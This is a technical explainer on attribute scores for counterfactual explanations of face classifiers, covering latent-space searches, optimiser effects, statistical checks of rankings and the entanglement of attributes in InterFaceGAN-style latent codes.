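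The absolute version can detect an attribute that changes a lot but in different directions for different faces, which would cancel out in the signed version. However, it also accumulates noise, because random errors in an attribute model's scores tend to cancel in the signed sum but all add to the attribute's measured importance in the absolute sum. The signed version needs a classifier with two answers. With ten digits, there are 90 ordered pairs of original and target answer, and "direction" has to refer to one of them.

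Goldwasser and Hooker's claim that earlier work had no such measures or totals is too strong. Joshi and colleagues trained two classifiers of hair colour, one on ordinary data and one on data in which all the black-haired people were men and all the blond people were women. They then ran a separate gender classifier on the counterfactuals. Its prediction differed from the original gender in 17% of cases for the first hair classifier and 43% for the second. For blond women, the figures were 5% and 50%. Each percentage is effectively a global score for a single attribute, although it counts changes instead of measuring them.

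*Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2019) went further for individual faces and listed the five attributes that had changed most, with the size of each change. Its generator took 13 named attributes as input, and the search adjusted all of them directly except young/old. The method needed no attribute models, but it could only report on attributes built into the generator. The 2025 recipe's contribution seems to be the combination of signed amounts for any labelled attribute, a general-purpose generator, and totals over images.

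### Where the classifier enters

The classifier influences the scores only through the altered picture, and one can trace this influence step by step. For one plain step that raises the output, the code changes by Δz = η∇f(G(z)). The weighted sum of attribute a is u_a = c_a + β_a·z, and so it changes by

Δu_a = β_a·Δz = η β_a·∇f(G(z))

The product β_a·∇f(G(z)) is the slope of the classifier's output along β_a, multiplied by the length of β_a. A step along the gradient increases the lipstick model's weighted sum if moving the code towards "more lipstick" would raise the classifier's output, and decreases it if that move would lower the output. The formula resembles the one for concept activation vectors, which uses directions in the classifier's own activations.

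In the running example, the product is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0 = 0.6. The first step lowers the output with η = 0.5, so u changes by −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3. Multiplying this by the slope of the logistic curve, p(1 − p), which is 0.197 at p = 0.731, gives a predicted change in the score of −0.059. The actual change is −0.063.

The derivation also justifies the sign s_i in the signed global score. A step that lowers the output reverses the sign of Δu_a, and multiplying by s_i = −1 undoes the reversal. For single small steps, every term in the signed sum is therefore a positive multiple of the classifier's slope along β_a, whether the step raises or lowers the output.

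A real search takes many steps. The changes in the weighted sum still add up exactly,

u_a(z') − u_a(z) = η β_a·Σ_t ∇f(G(z_t))

but each gradient comes from a different picture. A large total may mean that the output had a steep slope along β_a at the original face, or that it acquired one only after thirty steps had already altered the face. The score doesn't distinguish between them. An earlier method avoids this mixture. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, computed the gradient once, at the original code, and moved along that straight line by an amount λ. The change in u_a is then exactly λβ_a·∇f(G(z)), however large λ is. The price is that the line may stop being a good route to the target once the true gradient has turned.

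The choice of optimiser causes a second departure. Goldwasser and Hooker did not take plain steps but used Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.01. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define it, the optimiser keeps two running averages for each entry of the code, one of the gradient and one of its square, and moves the entry by

η × (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)

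apart from small corrections. A steep slope and a shallow one thus lead to steps of similar size, usually no larger than η. At a rate of 0.01, moving the first entry from 1.0 to −0.5 would take about 150 steps. On the first step the two averages cancel almost completely, so that each entry moves by η in the direction of its gradient's sign, as Ling, Sharp and Jacobson (2022), in *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization*, point out.

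Using Adam instead of a plain gradient step can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose the search raises the classifier's output, the gradient is (0.1, 0.9), and the lipstick coefficients are β = (2, −1). The slope product for lipstick is 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.7, so a plain step with η = 0.01 lowers the weighted sum by 0.007. Adam's first step adds 0.01 to both entries, which raises the sum by 0.01 × (2 − 1) = 0.01. The lipstick score is then positive even though the classifier's output falls along β.

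With 512 entries, such reversals are probably less common. If the entries of the gradient have a bell-shaped distribution around zero, the vector of their signs makes an angle of about 37 degrees with the gradient. The sign would mostly stay the same for attributes with a steep slope but could easily flip for those with a slope near zero. The angle would be larger if a few entries were much larger in magnitude than the rest.

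Adam's path also depends on the axes of the latent space. Ling and colleagues showed that rotating a problem's coordinates changes where Adam ends up, even when the quantity being minimised stays the same. Rotating the latent space does not change a Ridge attribute model's predictions, but it can change the scores, because Adam can reach a different counterfactual. Ling and colleagues propose a variant that divides the whole gradient by a single number, so the first step keeps the gradient's direction. This variant would be an easy substitute for Adam if one wanted scores closer to the slopes.

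### What a score depends on

Some feature attribution methods divide up a classifier's output among the input's features. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares an input image with a baseline, such as a black image, and gives each pixel a number. These numbers add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images, a property called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning.

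Attribute scores need not sum to the change in the classifier's output. In the running example the output fell by 0.45, while lipstick alone scored −0.612. Adding "heavy makeup" to the list might contribute another −0.6 without altering the lipstick score, since each attribute has its own model. The total grows with the length of the list. The lipstick score compares the two pictures in units of the lipstick model's probability, so −0.612 does not mean that lipstick accounts for 61% of the change in the classifier's output.

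Completeness does hold for the latent entries. Each of the 512 entries contributes its slope times its movement, summed along the path, and with small enough steps these contributions add up to the −0.45 change in the classifier's output. But the entries have no names, and their contributions can't be divided uniquely among overlapping attributes such as lipstick and makeup.

Scores also depend on which counterfactual the search finds. A classifier's boundary usually has many points near a given face, and the search might reach one by making the hair greyer and another by adding glasses. The score also depends on when the search stops. In the running example, the classifier's answer flips after five of the ten steps, and stopping there would have given lipstick a little over half the score it received.

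The route through latent space can affect how much the input changes, as an experiment on tabular data shows. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) used census records and an income classifier to compare ordinary gradient steps in a VAE's latent space with steps corrected for the way the generator stretches and bends that space. Both searches used the same classifier and starting records, and both flipped at least 96% of the classifier's decisions. After 100 steps, the summed change to a record averaged 3.37 for ordinary steps and 1.44 for corrected ones. Another advantage of the corrected path is that it doesn't depend on the choice of latent coordinates. Whether the correction would change the ranking of facial attributes is an open question.

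The generative model can also affect the scores. Cohen and colleagues varied the length of an autoencoder's latent code while explaining a classifier's prediction of an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. With long codes, the counterfactual images showed spotty changes that did not clearly alter the condition. Shorter codes gave visible control over the size of the heart, but the shortest lost small features such as ribs. An attribute score computed from these counterfactuals could therefore differ with code length, even for the same classifier.

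A last choice is which code to use for x'. The definition of g_a uses E(x'), obtained by encoding the altered picture, but the search already ends with a code z' that produces this picture. The two codes would be equal if encoding exactly reversed generation, but it generally doesn't. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) found that the encoder of an ordinarily trained VAE does not map the generator's pictures back to the codes that produced them, and that images of coloured digits drift when repeatedly encoded and decoded. If E(x') were (−0.3, 0.5) instead of (−0.5, 0.5), the lipstick prediction would be 0.168 and the score −0.563.

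Using z' directly avoids this error, but the search may have moved z' into a region with no training codes. The fresh encoding E(x') could be closer to the codes used to fit the attribute models. A researcher can compute both and treat a large gap between them as a warning. In either case, it makes sense to treat the two pictures alike, by comparing z' with z, or E(x') with E(G(z)), so that the reconstruction error doesn't affect only one side.

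### Scoring counterfactuals from other methods

The formula for φ_a applies to any altered picture that the encoder can handle, including one made by a diffusion model or by a person with photo-editing software. Even two photographs of different people would get scores, though these would give no information about a classifier.

Attribute scores resemble the "mean number of attribute changes", a metric already used to compare counterfactual methods, but they also record the size of each change. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines the metric by counting the attributes whose probability crosses a threshold, typically 0.5, according to a separate network that works from pixels. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall in lipstick from 0.731 to 0.119 counts as one change, and so does a fall from 0.51 to 0.49, while a rise from 0.02 to 0.45 counts as none.

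Researchers also use the count to judge counterfactual methods, taking a low number as a sign that a method alters the intended attribute and leaves the others alone. But according to the 2023 paper, extra changes may come from spurious correlations in the classifier, in which case they raise the count even though the method is not at fault. Attribute scores carry the opposite risk, that changes introduced by the method will be attributed to the classifier.

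That risk is real for methods that use additional models. DVCE, a diffusion-based method, steers its search with a second classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. When the directions suggested by the two classifiers differ too much, DVCE replaces the one from the classifier under study. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* compared the two directions for 100 images and found an angle above 60 degrees in about 98% of cases. The second classifier therefore had a large influence on the pictures, and scores computed from them would describe a mixture of the two classifiers.

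### A search with a single step

When a logistic regression on the codes stands in for the classifier, the search needs no iteration. Let p be this model's prediction at z, with coefficient vector β, and let p' be the desired prediction. The gradient of the prediction is p(1 − p)β, which points along β everywhere, so plain gradient steps would never leave the line z' = z + η'β. On that line the weighted sum is

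u' = c + β·(z + η'β) = u + η'‖β‖²

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Since u is the log-odds of p, written logit p, solving for η' gives

η' = (logit p' − logit p) / ‖β‖²

For the lipstick model, ‖β‖² = 5. To lower the prediction from 0.731 to 0.119, the log-odds must fall from 1.0 to −2.0, so η' = −3/5 = −0.6 and the new code is (1.0, 0.5) − 0.6 × (2, −1) = (−0.2, 1.1). The code in the running example, (−0.5, 0.5), gets the same lipstick prediction, but it is 1.5 units from the start, while the new code is 1.34 units away. Moving along β is the shortest way to reach any given prediction if distance is measured as though the latent space were flat.

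Goldwasser and Hooker use this step to produce counterfactuals in the style of InterFaceGAN, the method of *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, and then score them with the same attribute models. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar step. It trains a linear model w to imitate the classifier in a latent space, then moves the code z along a chosen direction v to z' = z − [2(w·z)/(w·v)]v. This makes w·z' equal to −w·z, which corresponds to replacing a probability p with 1 − p in a logistic model without an intercept. If v is nearly perpendicular to w, the denominator is close to zero and the step becomes very large.

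These methods are fast because they leave the classifier f out of the search. The new code is certain to change the linear model's prediction, but f still has to be run on the new image to find out whether its decision changes too. A step along the coefficient vector β_t of a target model changes the weighted sum of attribute a by η'β_a·β_t, which depends on the angle between the two coefficient vectors and contains no gradient of f. If β_t was fitted to human labels of age, the scores show how the lipstick and age models are related in the latent space, and they would be the same for every age classifier. The scores can depend on a particular classifier only if β_t was fitted to that classifier's outputs.

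## What did the scores show on face classifiers?

Goldwasser and Hooker tried the search on handwritten digits and on faces, but computed attribute scores only for the faces. The digits came from MNIST, which has no labels for properties such as stroke length. They trained a small digit classifier for only one pass through the data, so that it would still make mistakes to explain, and it reached 97% accuracy. The generative model was a VAE with codes of 64 numbers. In one example, the classifier had mistaken a 6 for a 0 and given "6" a probability of 0.15. Encoding and decoding the digit raised this probability to 0.27 before the search began. The search then lengthened the stroke at the top left, and after 1,000 steps the probability was 0.70.

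### The face experiments

For the faces, Goldwasser and Hooker trained a StyleGAN3 on CelebA and found the latent code of each photograph by step-by-step optimisation. They then trained four classifiers, each a small five-layer convolutional network, which scans an image with learned filters. On test images, the networks predicted "Attractive" with 80% accuracy, "Young" with 87%, "Male" with 90% and "Smiling" with 91%. Goldwasser and Hooker merged some of CelebA's 40 labels and dropped others, which left 26 attributes to score.

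Goldwasser and Hooker gave no scores for the smiling classifier because they considered a smile too simple to need them. They show six altered faces for this classifier. The change is obvious in three of them, but in the other three it is so subtle that a viewer has to look closely to see whether the person is still smiling.

Each of the other three classifiers has one example face, shown with its five largest scores. All fifteen scores are negative, so every listed attribute became weaker. A woman classified as young by the age classifier lost dark hair, heavy makeup, straight hair, lipstick and an oval face, in that order. The face for the attractiveness classifier became less overweight, with lower cheekbones, a smaller nose, less sign of earrings and less narrow eyes. The third face changed to "male" and lost heavy makeup, lipstick, arched eyebrows, wavy hair and a pointy nose.

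The global scores are signed averages over 100 counterfactuals for each classifier. The table groups the top five attributes by the direction they moved.

| Answer | Stronger as the face moves towards this answer | Weaker | Approximate top of the chart's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | heavy makeup, lipstick, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows | high cheekbones | 0.04 |
| Attractive | heavy makeup, lipstick, arched eyebrows | big nose, overweight | 0.05 |
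| Male | facial hair | lipstick, heavy makeup, arched eyebrows, wavy hair | 0.3 |

The size of the scores matters as much as their ranking. Changing the age classifier's answer changed the predicted probability of heavy makeup by about four percentage points on average, while the largest changes for the gender classifier were several times greater. A small average could mean that makeup changed slightly in most faces, that larger changes cancelled out, or that the makeup model was already nearly certain about many faces.

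Hair often greys with age, and hair colour ranked first for the one woman who aged, but it is not among the global top five attributes for age. One possible reason is that hair became darker in some of the youthful counterfactuals and blonder in others.

Makeup and lipstick are the top two attributes for all three classifiers. The classifiers may well respond to cosmetics, but the lipstick model may be measuring feminine appearance in general, given the correlations among CelebA's labels. Goldwasser and Hooker left out the "male" label, whose score would at least have shown whether apparent gender shifted along with age and attractiveness.

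### A comparison with linear directions

Goldwasser and Hooker compared these results with their InterFaceGAN-style counterfactuals, which follow a logistic model's coefficient vector instead of the classifier's gradient. The convolutional networks were about three percentage points more accurate than the logistic models on youth and attractiveness. The linear direction for youth also mixed age with masculinity. They judged their own method's pictures better for some classes, but acknowledged that the two methods had explained different classifiers.

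This comparison gives some reason to search with the gradient of the actual classifier, but it doesn't show that the gradient search avoids the same mixture. The faces that the gradient search made more youthful gained makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows, much as one would expect if they had also become more feminine.

### Changes that no score could register

Goldwasser and Hooker show two kinds of failure. In the first, StyleGAN3 reconstructs a face badly, so the search starts from a noticeably different picture. They suggest using generators with built-in encoders instead.

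The other failure involves a counterfactual for the gender classifier in which the person's hair became visibly shorter. CelebA has no label for hair length, so no score captured the change. Goldwasser and Hooker say "wavy hair" appears in the gender results because it was the nearest available attribute. A reader with only the chart would conclude that the classifier associates wavy hair with women, when the relevant difference may have been length.

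A viewer can spot missing hair in a single pair of pictures, but nobody will notice it in an average over 100 faces.

The scored list also left out the four labels that the classifiers had been trained to predict. Goldwasser and Hooker wanted to describe subjective judgements in terms of more objective features, and explaining a "young" prediction by the face's youth would be unhelpful. But because all four labels were left out for every classifier, the charts could not show directly whether the attractiveness classifier relied heavily on youth, or the age classifier on smiles. Any such influence would have appeared in the scores of other attributes or not at all.

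"High cheekbones" may be an example. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest that it appears in the results for age because cheekbones become more pronounced with time. Two annotators agreed on this label about as often as if they had guessed. CelebA's own labels could still follow a consistent visual cue, such as the way a smile lifts the cheeks, in which case the score might reflect smiling instead.

They also propose a version of the search that would leave nothing unexplained. At each step, the program would keep only the part of the gradient that lies in the space spanned by the coefficient vectors. If B is a matrix with one coefficient vector per column, the step would follow

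B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ ∇f(G(z))

instead of ∇f(G(z)). With 26 attributes, the search could move in at most 26 of the 512 dimensions. The scores would then account for the whole movement of the code, but if the classifier relied on hair length, the restriction would tend to hide that fact. Hair could still get shorter as well, if the direction for wavy hair also happened to change its length.

### How strong is the evidence?

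The main support for the scores is Goldwasser and Hooker's own judgement that the top features are "highly intuitive" and that the scores accurately describe the example faces. They did not train a classifier with a known bias to test whether the scores would find it, or ask other people to check the descriptions. The charts have no error bars. They omitted a benchmark against other methods because they were aiming for the method that is easiest to implement, not the one with the best pictures, and because they considered the scores to be the first of their kind.

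Intuition is a weak check here because people can find intuitive explanations for opposite results. If the young faces had gained higher cheekbones, one could have said that faces sag with age. The classifiers and the attribute models also learned from the same set of labels, in which youth, femininity and cosmetics are correlated, so a plausible list of attributes is likely even if the scores are poor at distinguishing classifiers.

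On their poster, Goldwasser and Hooker suggest that global scores could help developers decide whether to improve a model, block its deployment or recommend its adoption. The face experiments are too limited to support such decisions.

They report no error bars, but they point to a procedure that Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) developed in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* for scores that vary with random sampling. Another 100 faces would give somewhat different averages, and two attributes with similar scores might swap places. The procedure estimates which places in a ranking are stable.

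The procedure corrects for the fact that the top attribute was selected for its high observed score, which may be partly due to chance. A plain comparison with second place would ignore this and overstate the evidence for first place. For each rival, the procedure computes how likely such a high score would be, given that the attribute came first, if its true average were no higher than the rival's. The largest of these probabilities is the p-value for first place. If it is no greater than a chosen error rate α, first place is verified, and the procedure then tests second place against everything below it, stopping at the first failure. A second version fixes a number K in advance and tests whether the K highest-scoring attributes belong in the top K, regardless of order.

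When the runner-up is the most serious rival, the test for first place reduces to a simple condition:

(m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n) > z

m₁ and m₂ are the two average scores, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the individual scores, n is the number of faces, and z is the cut-off from the normal distribution for α/2, which is 1.96 when α is 0.05. Suppose makeup averages 0.04 and lipstick 0.03 over 100 faces, and the individual scores for each have a standard deviation of 0.10. The left side is then 0.01/0.014, or about 0.7, which is below 1.96, so the scores don't establish that makeup has the higher average. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 770 faces. These standard deviations are invented, but the averages are similar in size to those found for age and attractiveness, so the order of the bars in those two charts may well be partly due to chance.

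Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedure on two popular kinds of importance score, SHAP and LIME, for classifiers of tabular data. With SHAP scores on five datasets, the rate of false verifications never exceeded α. On a dataset of German credit applications, with α at 0.05, the procedure couldn't verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants. They recommend the procedure for the global attribute scores but don't report testing it on the faces.

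Applying the procedure to these scores would take some care, because its guarantee assumes that the scores of different features are independent, and a face that loses lipstick usually loses makeup too. When scores are positively correlated like this, the formula overstates the noise in their difference and the test becomes too cautious. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. Even a verified ranking would only mean that more faces from the same source would probably give the same order. The same attribute models would score those faces, so any confusion between lipstick and femininity would recur. The procedure also doesn't test whether the classifier uses the top attribute.

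### Earlier measurements of attribute change

The Goldwasser and Hooker poster states that "No prior works ground image changes with objective metrics". Several later studies resemble the 2025 scores even more closely than the exceptions from 2018 and 2019 described above.

Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, counted how many attributes changed in each counterfactual, using a separate face-recognition network to detect the changes. For a youth classifier, the average ranged from 3.7 to 6.9, depending on the method. They also ran a kind of test that the 2025 experiments lack. They trained one smile classifier on data in which all the men smiled and none of the women did, and another on data without this bias. Then they measured how often the counterfactuals changed a person's apparent gender and compared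 the result with an estimate of each classifier's actual bias.

| Classifier and target answer | Counterfactuals in which gender changed | Estimated actual bias |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, "smiling" | 22% | 75% |
| Biased, "not smiling" | 36% | 67% |
| Unbiased, "smiling" | 10% | 4% |
| Unbiased, "not smiling" | 7% | 0% |

These figures are for DiVE, their own method. It detected the planted bias but greatly underestimated it, and it also changed the gender of some faces when the classifier had almost no such bias. Two rival methods had similar problems. If the same holds for Counterfactual Attacks, the size of a global score is a poor guide to the size of a bias. The 2025 list would also have suited this test poorly, since gender could have appeared only through attributes such as lipstick and facial hair.

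The signed difference itself appears in the paper that introduced DiME. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, define the change in attribute a as

δ_a(x) = O_a(x') − O_a(x)

where O_a is the yes-or-no answer of a network trained to recognise the attribute. The value is therefore −1, 0 or 1. Replacing O_a with the probability from a logistic model on latent codes gives the attribute score for a yes-or-no attribute.

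Jeanneret and colleagues proposed the correlation difference to replace the mean number of attribute changes, which, as noted above, can count against a method that reveals spurious correlations. For each attribute, they compute how its change correlates with the change in the target attribute over many faces, and compare this with the correlation between the two labels in the dataset. They then add up the absolute differences. For smiling, DiME looked clearly better than DiVE on the mean number of changes (3.72 against 4.63), but the two were almost level on the correlation difference (2.30 and 2.36). *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* gives a version that uses predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

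The correlation difference also has a weakness, because it rewards counterfactuals that reproduce the correlations in the data. If a classifier has learned only some of those correlations, a faithful explanation of it would do poorly on this measure.

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) also evaluated more than the target label, computing a score for smiling and for four other labels on a high-resolution version of CelebA.

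Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues (2022) computed importance scores in the stricter sense, which divide the change in the classifier's output among the attributes, in *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models*. They trained a network to shift any combination of five attributes in a StyleGAN2 code, and ran an attractiveness classifier on the resulting pictures. Each attribute's score is its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, which averages the attribute's effect over all the orders in which the changes could be added. For example, if ageing a face lowers the output by 0.20, baldness lowers it by 0.30, and both together lower it by 0.60, then baldness accounts for 0.30 when added first and 0.40 when added second. Its share is the average, 0.35, and ageing gets the remaining 0.25.

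For one face, the five changes together lowered the output from 0.73 to 0.12. Increased baldness accounted for 0.34 of the drop and reduced youth for 0.28. Less makeup and less blond hair contributed little, and a more masculine appearance slightly raised the output. Unlike the 2025 scores, these shares are in units of the classifier's output and add up to its total change, apart from rounding. But the researcher has to choose the attributes and the direction of change in advance, and the number of combinations doubles with each added attribute. Five attributes need 32 pictures per face, and an exact calculation for 26 would need about 67 million.

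Youth, the second-largest influence on that face, was one of the four labels that Goldwasser and Hooker did not score. The two studies explained different classifiers, so the result doesn't apply directly to theirs, but it suggests that leaving youth out could matter for attractiveness.

These studies further reduce what is new about the 2025 scores to two things. The scores use linear models that need little compute instead of a recognition network, and they present averaged changes as a ranked explanation of the classifier instead of a grade for the counterfactual method.

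### Measurement since 2025

No independent group appears to have repeated the face experiments by December 2026, and newer image counterfactual methods mostly use older measures. *MaskDiME* (2026) reports the mean number of attribute changes and the correlation difference on CelebA. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* compares results on CelebA by realism, how often the decision changes and a general measure of sparsity, but uses no named attributes.

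Other researchers have followed up an attribute change with a direct test. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, studied a network that estimates age in years. They too reported the number of changed attributes, which averaged 2.68 for a search over pixels and 3.61 for one over latent codes. They noticed in the pictures that the latent search often added glasses to make a young person seem older. When they used an image editor to add glasses to a small sample of faces, the estimated age rose by seven years on average and by eleven for one person. A ranked list of attribute scores might have singled out glasses, which a count of changed attributes could not do, and this is perhaps the best practical reason to compute such a list.

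In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) start with a dictionary of directions in the representation space of a large pretrained image model and edit pictures along one direction at a time. They rank each direction by the edits that both changed the real classifier's decision and demonstrably moved the intended component. For a classifier of freight and passenger cars, a direction named "tracks" produced 40 such changes and exposed a shortcut the classifier had learned.

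The dictionary's directions need no human labels, so an incomplete attribute list like CelebA's is less of a problem. However, the directions are named automatically, and the names can be misleading. The pictures showed that "tracks" corresponded to a central view down a receding railway line, and that a direction called "bin" changed the body of the car.

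## How well can a linear model read attributes from a latent code?

An attribute model's prediction depends on a single number, the weighted sum u. The method therefore assumes that an attribute changes steadily as the latent code moves in one direction. For a yes-or-no attribute, a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction should separate the codes of faces with the attribute from the rest. Such an attribute is linearly separable, and the boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent in 512 dimensions of a plane in three.

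### The InterFaceGAN experiments

InterFaceGAN tested this assumption on generated faces. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* introduced the method in 2019, and *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extended it. The researchers generated 500,000 faces from random codes, so they knew each face's exact code. A neural network trained on CelebA's labels scored every face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, the researchers kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They fitted a linear support vector machine to 70% of these faces, then tested it on the other 30% and on the remaining 480,000. This type of model looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two groups. The table gives the accuracy for PGGAN, an older generator.

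| Test faces | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 clear-cut faces | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| The other 480,000 | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The first row overstates how well the models would do on ordinary pictures, because the clear-cut faces come from the top and bottom 2% for each attribute. Even a badly tilted boundary will separate the very old from the very young. Suppose an attribute's true strength and the model's weighted sum both have bell-shaped distributions, with a correlation of 0.7, and half of all faces have the attribute. The model then classifies about 75% of all faces correctly, but about 99% of those in the top and bottom 2%, which is close to the gap for age.

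The second row is also inexact, because the labels come from a network that makes mistakes on ambiguous faces. Some of the apparent errors may be the network's. Eyeglasses are also rare in PGGAN's pictures. If 5% of the faces wore them, a model that always predicted "no eyeglasses" would be right 95% of the time, well above 80.1%.

For StyleGAN, boundaries in both Z and W separated the clear-cut faces well, but on the other faces W did much better than Z, and better than PGGAN. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because the generator works directly from the W code, and because codes in W don't have to follow a bell-shaped distribution, so they can match the way attributes are distributed in real faces.

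A later study of diffusion models shows how much accuracy falls when an attribute is ambiguous. Some of these models always turn the same starting noise, or seed, into the same picture. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, trained neural networks to predict seven CelebA attributes of the final face from the seed alone. For the fifth of faces that a separate classifier had labelled most confidently, accuracy was 74% to 89%, depending on the attribute. For the least confident fifth, it was 49% to 52%, no better than guessing, even though these networks could learn far more complicated patterns than a linear model.

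Attribute scores depend heavily on ambiguous faces. The search for a counterfactual stops shortly after crossing the classifier's boundary, so a face altered to change an age classifier's decision will often look neither clearly young nor clearly old. Its age-related attributes are probably ambiguous too.

### Attributes that change together

Two attributes are entangled if changing one tends to change the other. One way to measure this is to compare their directions. Let n₁ and n₂ be their coefficient vectors, each scaled to length 1. The dot product n₁·n₂ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. If the codes come from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, as in PGGAN, the correlation between the two weighted sums over many faces equals this cosine. If the linear assumption is also roughly right, the correlation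 between the attributes in generated pictures should be similar to the cosine.

| Pair of attributes (PGGAN) | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The values in the two columns are close. Pose and smile were nearly independent of the other attributes on both measures. Shen and colleagues found similar correlations in PGGAN's training photographs, where older men were more likely to wear glasses. The generator reproduced this pattern, and the linear models reflected it.

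Scoring images again after an edit measures how entangled the attributes are in the images themselves. Shen and colleagues took 2,000 generated faces, moved each latent code along one attribute's direction, and used the scoring network to measure all five attributes again. In the next table, positive numbers mean older, more masculine or more likely to be wearing glasses.

| Attribute edited | Latent space | Change in age | Change in gender | Change in eyeglasses |
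|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | PGGAN | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Age | StyleGAN, Z | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Age | StyleGAN, W | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Gender | PGGAN | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Gender | StyleGAN, Z | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Gender | StyleGAN, W | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Eyeglasses | PGGAN | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Eyeglasses | StyleGAN, Z | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Eyeglasses | StyleGAN, W | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

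In PGGAN, moving a code along the eyeglasses direction changed the gender score more than the eyeglasses score. Adding glasses raised the age score of PGGAN's faces by 0.19, while ageing them raised the eyeglasses score by only 0.08. The cosine between the two attribute directions can't show this asymmetry, because it is the same in either order. However, the scoring network was trained on CelebA and may itself associate glasses with age, which would inflate some of these numbers. PGGAN and StyleGAN were also trained on different collections of photographs, so differences between their results may partly reflect the data rather than the generators.

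W has the least entanglement, but ageing a face there still raises the eyeglasses score by 0.20. The 2019 paper describes this as an age direction that includes eyeglasses. The directions for age and eyeglasses are almost at right angles, but that doesn't guarantee independence, because codes in W can vary more along some directions than others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the codes, the covariance between two weighted sums with weights n₁ and n₂ is n₁ᵀΣn₂, which can be large even when n₁·n₂ is zero.

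InterFaceGAN's remedy for entanglement is projection. To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, one moves the code along

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

instead of n₁. For age and gender in PGGAN this is n₁ − 0.49n₂. Its product with n₂ is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, so the move leaves the gender model's weighted sum unchanged. The cost is a weaker effect on age: after rescaling the new direction to length 1, one unit of movement changes the age sum by 0.87 instead of 1. To hold several attributes fixed, one subtracts the projection onto the space that all their directions span.

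Projection helps when the attributes' directions overlap and moving along them changes the picture as the linear models predict. In PGGAN, projection stopped faces from becoming masculine as they aged, and in StyleGAN's Z space it separated age from eyeglasses. It does almost nothing in W, where the overlap is already close to zero but glasses still appear as faces age. It also can't separate two attributes that share a direction, since the subtraction would leave nothing.

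Researchers still use and dispute this approach. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) fits linear predictors of facial muscle movements to the codes of a diffusion autoencoder. It conditions each predictor on the other movements, then projects the resulting direction away from unwanted attributes. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) replaces directions with a trained editing network, on the grounds that attribute directions often overlap and alter things they shouldn't.

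Projection helps with editing pictures but does not improve attribute models. Removing the makeup direction from a lipstick model's coefficient vector would change its predictions, probably for the worse on photographs where lipstick and makeup occur together. Goldwasser and Hooker saw a mixture of age and masculinity in their linear direction for youth, which is another case of entanglement.

### Other kinds of latent code

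The InterFaceGAN tests covered five attributes of generated faces, while the Lasso models of Badrinath and colleagues covered all 40 CelebA labels on real photographs. The Lasso models did best on the codes of a normalising flow and of a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that builds its codes from a fixed set of vectors. Accuracy for "Male" and "Heavy Makeup" reached about 80% on both, and on an ordinary VAE. Each test used only 200 codes, half with the attribute and half without, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points, and small differences between latent spaces could be due to chance.

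The diffusion model did poorly, but its codes were only photographs with a lot of noise added. Attributes are much easier to predict from the codes of diffusion autoencoders, which a trained encoder produces. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) reports results for each CelebA attribute as an AUROC, the probability that a random picture with the attribute gets a higher prediction than a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The original diffusion autoencoder, by Preechakul and colleagues, averaged 0.926, with 0.997 for eyeglasses, 0.988 for baldness, 0.976 for heavy makeup, 0.857 for brown hair and 0.766 for big lips.

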